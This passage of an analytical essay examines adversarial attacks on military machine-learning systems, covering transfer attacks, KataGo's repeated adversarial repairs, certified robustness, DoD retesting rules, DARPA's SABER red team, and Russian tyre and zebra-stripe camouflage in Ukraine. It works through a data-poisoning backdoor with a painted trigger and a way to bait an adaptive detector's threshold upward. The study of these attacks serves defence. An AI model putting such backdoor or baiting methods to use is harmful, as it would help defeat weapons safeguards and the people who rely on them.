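which gives q = 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever surrogate the opponent uses, so secrecy saves the owner 0.34 percentage points. The owner could even publish the value of q, as long as the opponent did not know which model was in use on a given occasion.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the opponent could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. These gains are very small. In the VNI-FGSM example, defended models get 28 per cent of images wrong without an attack. The attack adds about 8 points, and secrecy removes about a twenty-fifth of that increase. A captured drone could also reveal whether its model has a defence.

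Earlier evaluations had built their attacks only on undefended surrogate models. When the attacker could choose a defended surrogate, the added damage to defended models was 3.7 times as large on CIFAR-10 and about twice as large on ImageNet. The surrogate did not have to be particularly robust. An owner who tests a hardened recogniser only with attacks built on ordinary models will therefore underestimate the risk.

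The surrogates and targets in this study learned from the same public image collections. A military opponent may have to use different pictures of the same vehicles, which would probably weaken transfer. But both sides may start from the same public model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) lists a common starting model among the conditions that make different models' errors coincide.

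### Fielding several different models

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that owners would gain more by mixing defences that fail in different ways, though they did not test this. An owner could apply the idea to a fleet by installing different networks in different drones. Suppose the fleet uses k networks in equal numbers, and an attack that always beats one of them beats each of the others with probability t. The share of the fleet that it beats is

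(1 + (k − 1)t)/k.

If a fleet is split evenly among four networks, an attack that works against only one of them beats 25 per cent of the fleet. If the attack also works 14 per cent of the time against the other three, it beats about 36 per cent of the fleet, and if it works 80 per cent of the time against them, it beats 85 per cent.

With a mixed fleet, an opponent also has to capture more than one drone. Collecting all four networks would take about eight intact drones on average, because some would carry the same network. But an opponent who had all four could use them together to build a single attack, as in the benchmark where one attack beat four networks more than 99 per cent of the time.

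Even a little variety can make an opponent more cautious, as the T5's two types of amplifier did with the British. Making the networks fail differently is harder. The easiest method is to train the same design again from a new random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tried this with two language models that grade other models' answers, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship. Using different types of model may help more. Li and colleagues found that two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors on CIFAR-10, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of other types of model. However, those other types included simple statistical methods that would make poor target recognisers, and the experiment used only 2,000 training images.

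Capable models may also be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42 per cent of the time on one dataset and 60 per cent on another. More accurate models did so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend.

Using systems from separate developers doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Part of that correlation must come from events that would have surprised any forecaster. All of these studies concern ordinary mistakes by language models, so a drone's owner has reason for caution but can't use them to estimate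 how often an attack would transfer.

Switching between defences can fail too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight "purifiers", programs that clean up an image before the recogniser receives it. They used different techniques, including blurring, compression and image-generating networks. An attack built on a ninth purifier got past each of the eight on 58 to 96 per cent of images. All eight passed their output to the same recogniser, which may have helped the attack. However, attacks built on simple blurring filters seldom got past most of the stronger purifiers. The team recommends that designers make "vulnerability diversity" a goal in itself.

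Using several different networks across a fleet multiplies the testing. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) concludes that nobody can test a model against every attack from every possible surrogate. It recommends using more than two surrogates, including at least one similar to the model and one very different from it. An owner with four networks would have to do this four times, and would also need to check how well attacks transfer between each network and the other three. If ordinary reliability testing takes 300 flights for one network, it takes 1,200 for four. Unless all four are equally good, most of the fleet also flies with a worse network than the owner's best.

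The supply burden depends on how the drones differ. If only the weights differ, a factory can build identical drones and load different files, although someone has to track which drone carries which network and prepare every correction four times. Different cameras or computers require separate parts and smaller production runs. Varying the hardware is more expensive, but it is also more likely to stop one trick from working on every drone, because a paint pattern designed for a colour camera may have no effect on an infrared one. Networks that differ only in their random seed can still share many mistakes.

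## Does the ability to retrain favour the system's owner?

Hand-coded weapons changed slowly because engineers had built their rules into hardware. An improved seeker for the T5, for example, required a new torpedo. A learned policy is a file of weights, so its owner can correct a fault by training the network further and copying the new file to every drone. This might take days, whereas a new seeker took months.

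DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, expects the advantage in future conflicts to go to the side that can fix and improve its software most quickly and reliably. If so, an opponent who finds a weakness in a learned policy may have only a few days to use it. But this depends on whether retraining removes weaknesses and whether the owner controls what the policy learns from.

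### Repairing KataGo

The usual fix is adversarial training, which means retraining a system on successful attacks, and the best-documented attempt is KataGo's. From December 2022, its main training run started 0.08 per cent of practice games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues report that the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other dangerous rings. KataGo played these games against itself, so its training data included many more rings that looked safe but were later captured.

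The repair stopped the original adversary completely. The team then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. The new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one. KataGo resisted better when it searched further ahead. One of the retrained adversaries won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, but 27 per cent when it used 65,536.

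Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings, involving Go's superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary set up places where KataGo could give away two stones for no benefit, and KataGo did so. KataGo would normally have taken one stone back at once, but the rule forbade it because that would have recreated an earlier position. The adversary therefore kept its gain, and a group of its stones that had been effectively captured survived.

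*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, which was still harmless. It made the same mistake at moves 344 and 366, reviving two of the adversary's groups, and lost the game. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. It won far less often when KataGo searched more deeply. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

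In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. The attackers responded with another adversary, which built larger rings and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. After about seventeen months of repairs, KataGo still had the same general weakness, even though the attackers had told its developer how each attack worked, which a military owner would have to figure out alone.

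### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair, starting again from the original KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its practice games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its ordinary skill.

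The final version of KataGo was weaker than the original, which won 66 per cent of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, losing only a few per cent of games. But the ninth adversary, trained after the last repair, won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

The team then trained a fresh adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds, starting from a copy of the original adversary made before it learned the ring attack. The fresh adversary still found a new version of that attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and further training did not help.

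| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
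| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The fresh adversary used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program it attacked, but the program's total includes the computing it needed to learn Go. Training the original KataGo took about 21,700 days on one data-centre graphics processor, and the nine rounds of hardening added about 6,600. The fresh adversary took 1,401 days, roughly a fifth of the hardening time. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, training the adversary would cost about $34,000.

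### What the repairs achieved

These results may mean that adversarial training teaches a network to handle the attacks it was trained on and little else. Every adversary in the nine rounds won by capturing a ring. The rings differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally easily, but KataGo's training on one version did not carry over smoothly to the next.

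The other interpretation is that each repair increases the computing needed for the next attack. The original adversary still won most games when KataGo searched with ten million visits, whereas the fresh adversary won almost none when it searched with 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, concludes that finding new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo.

That conclusion holds only when KataGo searches deeply. At 256 visits, the fresh adversary won over 60 per cent of games after about 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired program. The repaired versions also remained weak when they searched very little. Neither Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent nor a drone's recogniser searches ahead, so the owners of such systems should expect results closer to KataGo's with few visits.

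The repairs did delay attackers, because an attack that worked on the old version usually failed on the repaired one until the adversary had trained against the new version. This delay matters a great deal in war because a military opponent may have to capture another drone after each update, whereas the Go team could run each new version as often as they liked. Frequent retraining therefore helps the owner most against an opponent who rarely recovers an intact copy.

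Human attackers also had mixed results. Kellin Pelrine copied the gift attack when KataGo did not search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. With the retrained ring attack, Pelrine failed more than twenty times before winning at 512 visits. With the larger ring attack, Pelrine beat the same December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. So the later attack, which came after another round of repairs, was easier for a person to use.

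Tseng and colleagues think a complete defence may still be possible, because blocking any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defended program. An owner who could generate varied attacks with much less computing could train against far more of them. The team also suggests training methods that use a population of different opponents.

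### A weakness that moved

A much smaller experiment gave a similar result outside games. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder uses measurements from the machine to infer whether an error has corrupted the stored information. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) trained an adversary to flip as few measurement bits as possible while fooling a neural-network decoder into reporting an error where there was none.

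The adversary succeeded on 91.2 per cent of test cases, with an average of 1.02 flips, and nearly always flipped the same bit. Ikeda then retrained the decoder to minimise a weighted sum of its errors on ordinary data and on the adversary's examples. The old adversary's success rate fell to 16.2 per cent. But when Ikeda trained a new adversary from scratch, it concentrated on a different bit. Successful attacks through the first bit had dropped by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339.

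The repair also reduced accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. That loss is bigger than it looks, because a decoder that always answered "no error" would score 92 per cent. Ikeda reports where the new adversary attacked but not its overall success rate, so the decoder may have become considerably safer even though its weakest point moved.

The decoder had only eight input bits, so an owner could check all 256 possible inputs, which is impossible with camera images. Flipping one of so few bits may also change the right answer, so the decoder may not have been wrong in some of the "successful" attacks.

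### Guarantees instead of repairs

Certified robustness avoids the cycle of attack and repair by proving that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter the model's answer. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. Let p₁ be the share of copies that get this answer and p₂ the share that get the next most common one, both adjusted for sampling error. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change unless an attacker alters the image by at least

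r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.32.

The size of an alteration is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, an attacker who spread a change of 0.32 evenly could alter each value by only 0.0008, about a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Repainting an object that fills 5 per cent of the picture, shifting those values by 0.5, would make a change of about 43, which is too large for the guarantee to apply.

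Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that guarantees like this do not yet amount to security. Montague works for DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. A certificate shows that small changes to an image will not alter the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. An attacked image can also receive a certificate, and the size of the certificate then measures how far the image is from being classified correctly. A model that gave every image the same answer with 75 per cent agreement would receive a certificate for each one.

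Certificates usually don't cover rotations or sabotage of the training data, and an attacker who can see them learns where not to search for attacks. Cullen and colleagues also worry that owners who trust a guarantee will neglect other precautions. But unlike adversarial training, a certificate holds whichever attack the opponent uses, so it covers small changes that nobody has thought of yet.

### From a failed mission to a corrected fleet

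Even when retraining would work, the owner first has to notice that a failure was an attack. A strike drone that misses usually destroys itself, and if jamming has cut its radio link, the owner never receives the images that fooled it. The only evidence may be a lower hit rate. Suppose drones normally hit half the time and a new disguise reduces this to 40 per cent. Over 100 sorties, chance alone typically shifts the hit rate by about 5 percentage points, so the owner needs roughly 100 sorties to be fairly confident that something has changed.

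The owner then has to find the cause. The German navy spent half a year looking for the cause of its U-boat losses in 1943. Easily updated software would not have shortened that search, because the Germans did not know what to fix.

After that, the owner needs examples. KataGo's developer could write down Go positions by hand and let the program play them out to learn who won. The owner of a recogniser has to photograph or simulate the disguised object from many angles and in different light, and people have to label the images. Retraining itself may take a day, as it did on the X-62A, or much longer for a large network.

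The owner then has to test the update for new faults, since the KataGo and decoder repairs both reduced ordinary performance. Finally, the update has to reach every drone, including those in storage or already at the front. Drones that miss it stay vulnerable to the old attacks and possibly to the newest ones too, since each adversary in the nine-round Go experiment could also beat earlier versions of the program. Likewise, an owner who goes back to an earlier version because an update caused trouble brings back its old weaknesses.

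Suppose an opponent needs A days after each update to find a new exploit, and the owner needs R days from its first use to field a correction. If this repeats, the fleet is exploitable for a fraction of the time equal to

R/(A + R).

With A = 90 and R = 30, that is a quarter of the time. If a captured copy and a good simulator cut A to 10, the share rises to three quarters, and the owner would have to cut R to about three days to bring it back to a quarter. Fast retraining is therefore worth much less if the opponent can also search quickly.

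This calculation assumes that the opponent uses each exploit as soon as they find it. They could instead save one for an important attack, as long as no routine update removed it first. The owner could then repair the system quickly, but only after the attack had succeeded.

### Rules for retesting

Peacetime rules can add to R. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate testing of any change made after a system's first operational test. Testers must check, with automated tools where feasible, that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Any new operating state the change creates needs further tests, and some changes may require another operational test of the whole system.

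The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new input data. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that its owner can correct unintended behaviour in good time.

A weapon that already has senior approval needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An update in response to a new kind of attack could require such a review. But a drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

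The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures. It tells testers to keep a separate set of test data, never share it with the developers, and add to it over time. They also have to watch for drift, a growing difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it learned from. Fielded systems should be able to return to an earlier version if an update performs badly. The manual notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, so a retrained network may differ from its predecessor in ways that the new examples do not explain.

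The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning because test procedures for it were not mature enough, so the manual covers the recognisers in today's drones much better than it covers learned manoeuvre.

Fully retesting every version would remove much of the speed that makes retraining attractive. In its guidance, the Department of Defense's research and engineering office accepts that systems that keep evolving can no longer be tested in a fixed configuration, and calls for testing to continue after fielding. It also warns that small input changes can cause chaotic changes in a machine-learning system's behaviour, so good results at two test points are weak evidence of how the system will behave between them. In a guidebook, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends continuous and adversarial testing.

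### Looking for faults before the enemy does

Owners can shorten the cycle by having a group called a red team attack their systems before an enemy does. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a model red team for military AI. According to its *SABER* page, DARPA started the programme because researchers had mostly tested attacks on AI under well-controlled conditions and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to systems on a battlefield were largely unknown.

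According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the red team in DARPA's SABER programme will prepare for four months, then spend nine months on four exercises against driverless ground vehicles, using the results of each to improve its methods. It will then repeat the process with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will get different amounts of information about a system so that the programme can measure how much access matters. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar (a laser range scanner), and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once.

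These exercises could help show, as the Go experiments cannot, how well attacks developed on a computer work despite weather, movement and several sensors. Most of the evidence was still to come in late 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

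Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that people have focused too much on the model. An opponent can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the communications or the path data takes to the model. If that data later goes into training, the opponent can influence what the next version learns.

### When the opponent supplies the lessons

KataGo's repair shows how little training data it takes to change a specific behaviour. David Wu thought that fewer than one natural game in a thousand contains a large, endangered ring. If he was right, starting another 0.08 per cent of games from such positions made them at least 1.8 times as common. Wu used this method to correct a fault, but someone with access to the training data could use it to create one. Some of the starting positions added later came from rings that online players had found, so people outside the project were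 already influencing what KataGo learned.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model behaves as the opponent wants. The crudest version lowers the model's overall accuracy, for example by mislabelling many pictures, and the owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model misbehaves only when a certain trigger is present.

Suppose a recogniser reports a truck in image x if s(x) + wt is above zero. Here s(x) is the image's score before accounting for a small painted mark, t is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not, and w is a weight set by training. An opponent slips 200 pictures of marked trucks, labelled "no truck", into a training collection of 100,000. If s(x) is usually about 5 for trucks, training can fit the false labels by pushing w below −5. A marked truck then scores below zero, so the recogniser doesn't report it.

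On any picture without the mark, t is zero and the score is s(x), so the backdoor has no effect and ordinary test pictures can't reveal it, however many the owner uses. The poisoned pictures make up only 0.2 per cent of the collection, but they include every example of the mark, so no other training pictures offset their effect. A real network would also have to learn to detect the mark, and training might change other weights too, but the backdoor would still be hard to find because ordinary test pictures don't contain the mark.

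Planting a trigger through the training data is much better for the opponent than searching for an accidental weakness, because they choose the trigger in advance and can pick something easy to paint or carry. The trigger may also survive retraining, because the owner doesn't know that it needs correcting. The equivalent for hand-coded weapons was sabotaging the design, which required someone inside the factory or design office. A learned system takes in data from many more sources, possibly including public image collections, contractors and the battlefield.

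The opponent usually has less control over battlefield data than this example assumes. They can decide what a drone's camera sees, but the owner's staff label the images. The opponent can still affect which vehicles, places and patterns appear most often, and staff under pressure may accept labels that software suggests. Checking each picture by eye is not a complete defence, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that image recognisers can learn useful patterns too faint for people to notice.

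Checking new training data for poisoning slows repair. An owner who retrains every night on that day's footage can respond quickly to a new disguise, such as fresh paint on a truck, but has little time to check where the footage came from or what else the system might learn from it. Waiting a month allows more checks but leaves the original weakness open in the meantime. The Department of Defense's test manual requires realistic survivability testing to include data poisoning, and test plans to allow for both accidental and malicious cases. DARPA's SABER page, however, still described poisoning as a theoretical risk that had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings.

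### Baiting a system that learns in use

An adaptive policy would shorten the repair cycle further, because it keeps learning during use. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such defences might help against adversaries like theirs, because the target would change while the adversary was still learning to beat it.

But an adaptive system can also learn the wrong lesson from inputs that an opponent chooses. Consider a simple detector that raises an alarm when a reading x exceeds the usual background level μ by more than a margin m. After every reading that causes no alarm, it updates the background level:

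μ ← μ + a(x − μ),

where a sets how quickly it adapts. This is useful when the weather changes or traffic increases. An opponent who keeps sending readings exactly at the limit, x = μ + m, never sets off the alarm but raises μ by am each time. With m = 10 and a = 0.01, each reading adds 0.1, so 400 readings add 40. The alarm then sounds only for readings more than 50 above the original background, and an intruder who produces 45 gets through.

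The owner can slow this down by reducing a, but the detector will then also adapt more slowly to real changes. The owner could also set a maximum for μ, which limits the damage but puts a fixed, hand-coded threshold back into the system that an opponent can try to find. When a neural network adapts, many weights change at once, so its owner may find it harder to choose a limit.

The T5 torpedo had a similar weakness, although it did not learn. A noisemaker raised its steering margin, but the margin fell again when the torpedo moved away. A learning system keeps the change after the input stops, so an opponent can bait it over several weeks and attack later.

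Armies have long used repeated false alarms to teach people to ignore real ones. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise. Such a mistake can be a reasonable inference from the evidence. With no other information, someone who has seen k false alarms in a row might use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next is real as 1/(k + 2), which is 10 per cent after eight false alarms.

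Human sentries can ask why the enemy keeps making the same harmless movement, and a commander can order them to treat every alarm as real, however many have been false. An adaptive policy has no equivalent of this suspicion unless its designers build one in. If a fleet shares its updates, bait shown to a few drones can affect the rest, whereas deceiving one sentry does not automatically change the judgement of the others. However, the owner of a learned system can restore the weights saved before the baiting began, which no army can do with its sentries. The owner first has to work out when the baiting began, and each reading that caused the drift may have looked normal.

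## What has happened to machine-vision drones in Ukraine?

Russia has twice tried to hide valuable targets from image recognition with materials any army has to hand. In 2023 ground crews laid old tyres on parked bombers, and in 2026 military trucks appeared with zebra stripes. Both were attempts to meet the fifth exploitation condition, a cheap physical way to trigger a failure. The war is the closest thing to a field test of the laboratory work on fooling image recognisers, but most of the public evidence is photographs and expert opinion.

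### Tyres on parked bombers

The tyres appeared in late August 2023 at Engels-2, a bomber base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes satellite images of at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres along the top of the fuselage and, on some aircraft, part of the wings. Russia had not used tyres in response to repeated earlier drone attacks on the base. But Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit land targets, and first used it that way on 23 August.

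A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the adapted missile uses satellite navigation to reach a chosen area, where its infrared camera searches for a match for an image loaded before launch. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres on a bomber could prevent a match by breaking up its infrared outline.

If that was the purpose, Russia first used the tyres against something close to hand-coded logic. Software can compare a camera image with a stored picture without a neural network, and there is no public evidence that the Neptune uses one. There was also no proof at the time that Ukraine's long-range drones could recognise aircraft by themselves. Learned recognition was still rare a year later. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine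 began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

The practice spread anyway. The Barents Observer's *Olenya airbase covers up amid drone fears* describes satellite images from August 2024 of an Arctic base 1,800 kilometres from Ukraine, where crews put tyres on the bombers as soon as the planes returned from a mission. Covering the 11 Tu-95MS bombers there would take about 440 tyres, at around 20 per wing. The tyres cost almost nothing, but crews have to remove them before every flight and put them back afterwards, and they would feed any fire that a small drone started.

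Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to attract missiles to places where there was no aircraft (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, 2024).

### The six-month update

The best-known statement about the tyres comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In a public discussion in September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she called them a "classic unclassified example" of a visual change that defeats image recognition. She said many computer-vision models that can find an aircraft from above have difficulty once there are tyres on its wings.

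Moore's remark falls short of confirming why Russia was using tyres, although The War Zone treated it as confirmation. She was explaining why soldiers need to be able to update their models, and she named no model and gave no accuracy figures. She may well have seen test results in her position, but her remark doesn't show how often the trick works or whether it ever saved a bomber.

Moore's main concern was speed. If retraining a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings takes six months, the enemy can put something else there the next day and break the model again. In the formula for the share of time that a fleet is exploitable, R/(A + R), her example has R = 180 days and A = 1 day, which gives more than 99 per cent. Updating the model weekly would cut this only to 88 per cent if the enemy still needed just a day, but to 19 per cent if the enemy needed a month to find something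 that worked. Moore's example assumes that whatever replaces the tyres works the first time, which the enemy can't count on.

The discussion's host, Gregory Allen, cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that models for Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics change that often. He contrasted this with driverless cars, whose designers can rely on stop signs still being red next week.

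Central Command responded by inviting companies to supply recognisers that soldiers could retrain without writing code. It received about 100 submissions and chose five. Five groups of users were to try them the following month without help from the companies, labelling new images when the enemy changed something. This could remove the delay in reporting a disguise to a distant engineering team, although the users would still have to find enough pictures of it.

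### Drones that reached the tyres

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes footage of drones closing in on aircraft with tyres on their wings. At one base, drones landed on the radar domes of two parked A-50 radar planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what appeared to be sandbags. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft, a claim nobody has independently confirmed. Janes, the defence intelligence company, counted five destroyed at Olenya, where radar images showed four wrecked Tu-95MS bombers.

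The tyres did not stop the attack, but people were flying the drones. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, operators outside Russia watched live video and steered over Russian mobile phone networks. Ukraine had studied old Soviet bombers in its museums to find their weak points, and may have used pictures of them to train recognition software for the drones. But nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone chose or struck a target by itself. A person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so we can learn little from the attack about whether a machine could.

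Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* makes a broader claim with the same problem, calling tyres on jets "repeatedly proven ineffective". Burned aircraft show that tyres do not protect against every attack. Judging the tyres' effect on machine vision would require knowing what was guiding each drone and how many other drones or missiles had failed to find their target.

### Trucks in zebra stripes

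By 2026 drones with some ability to find targets were attacking a much more common type of vehicle in "Logistics Lockdown", Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* summarises the defence ministry's account of how the drones work. An operator flies the drone to a target area, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer compares the ground below with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position, looks for military equipment in the live video, and puts a tracking marker on anything it recognises as a valid target. It then steers the drone into a dive.

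Russian bloggers began posting pictures of oddly painted trucks in late May. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reproduces one shared on 31 May, with a caption in which a blogger described the stripes as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified at least two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with broad, mostly straight stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered nearly the whole vehicle, including the wheels. At least some trucks seemed to have only white paint over their normal dark green.

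The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the Royal Navy painted ships in contrasting blocks so that submarine crews would misjudge their course and speed. The trucks' paint is supposed to work differently. Todd Humphreys says in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that it pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images the recogniser learned from.

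A recogniser usually gives each object a confidence score, and the software acts only when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and stripes lower a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.5. The drone then ignores the truck. The owner could lower the threshold to 0.4, but the drone might then attack tractors or sheds that score 0.45.

Even if the stripes lower the score in most images, a drone has many chances to recognise a truck as it approaches. Suppose the chance of recognising the truck in a single look falls from 90 to 20 per cent. If each look were independent, the drone would still have an 89 per cent chance of recognising the truck at least once in ten looks (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The real chance would be lower because successive frames are very similar. But a large drop in accuracy on separate photographs could still mean a much smaller drop in successful attacks.

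Russia apparently didn't need a computer to design the stripes. Nothing public suggests that it tested patterns against a copy of a Ukrainian model, although it had the materials to build an approximate copy. Ukrainian developers often start from open-source vision software, and CSIS describes one widely adaptable targeting kit, ZIR, whose makers trained it on open-source data. Russia would learn less from trials on the road than from tests on a copy, because it usually can't know whether a drone flew over a truck without recognising it.

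### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its recognisers on thousands of images of painted vehicles, but Russia could then change the paint and force Ukraine to retrain them again. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* also reports that AI experts expect a vivid pattern to stop working soon.

Newdick points out that drones could be retrained to look for these patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and anything painted with them must be hostile. A striped truck would then be easier to spot than a green one, and the Russians might not find out until they had lost several. But a recogniser that relied heavily on stripes would be easy to fool with decoys, such as a wreck or a sheet of plywood painted with stripes.

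Russia could respond by repeatedly changing the pattern. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard a limitless variety of patterns would be to overcome, and cites Moore's warning about spending much effort on computer vision for little gain. White paint is cheap, and painting a hundred trucks differently costs little more than painting them alike. Varying the patterns would also prevent Ukraine from collecting thousands of real images of any one pattern.

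How much Russia gains by repainting its trucks depends on whether a recogniser trained on many patterns can cope with a new one. Engineers can put random patterns on simulated trucks, so that paint stops being a useful clue and the network has to rely on shape, wheels or proportions. If this works, a new pattern gains Russia very little. If the network instead learns each pattern separately, as KataGo partly did with its rings of stones, Russia can stay ahead by repainting. No published test on the drones in service shows which is closer to the truth.

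Although paint is cheap, Russia may not be able to change the patterns on its trucks faster than Ukraine can change its software. Ukraine can copy one retrained network into every new drone, but Russia has to repaint trucks one at a time and keep each off the road until the paint dries. A strike drone flies only once, so new drones soon replace the ones carrying the old network, unless large stocks remain at the front.

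### Heat and human eyes

Newdick expects the stripes to have less effect on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, where an engine or a warm tyre stands out whatever its colour. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* reports that Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence publication, considers thermal sensors unaffected by a vehicle's paint.

That claim is probably too absolute. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or Russia adds thermal camouflage. The quality of the sensors and software matters too. Thermal cameras also raise a drone's price, so the cheapest drones may not carry them.

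Defense Express also makes a less convincing objection, that modern recognition software doesn't rely on the measurements of distance and movement that naval gunners made a century ago. This is a good reason not to treat the success of painted ships as evidence about painted trucks. But Humphreys's explanation doesn't depend on those measurements, because a recogniser can fail on an unfamiliar truck without estimating its distance.

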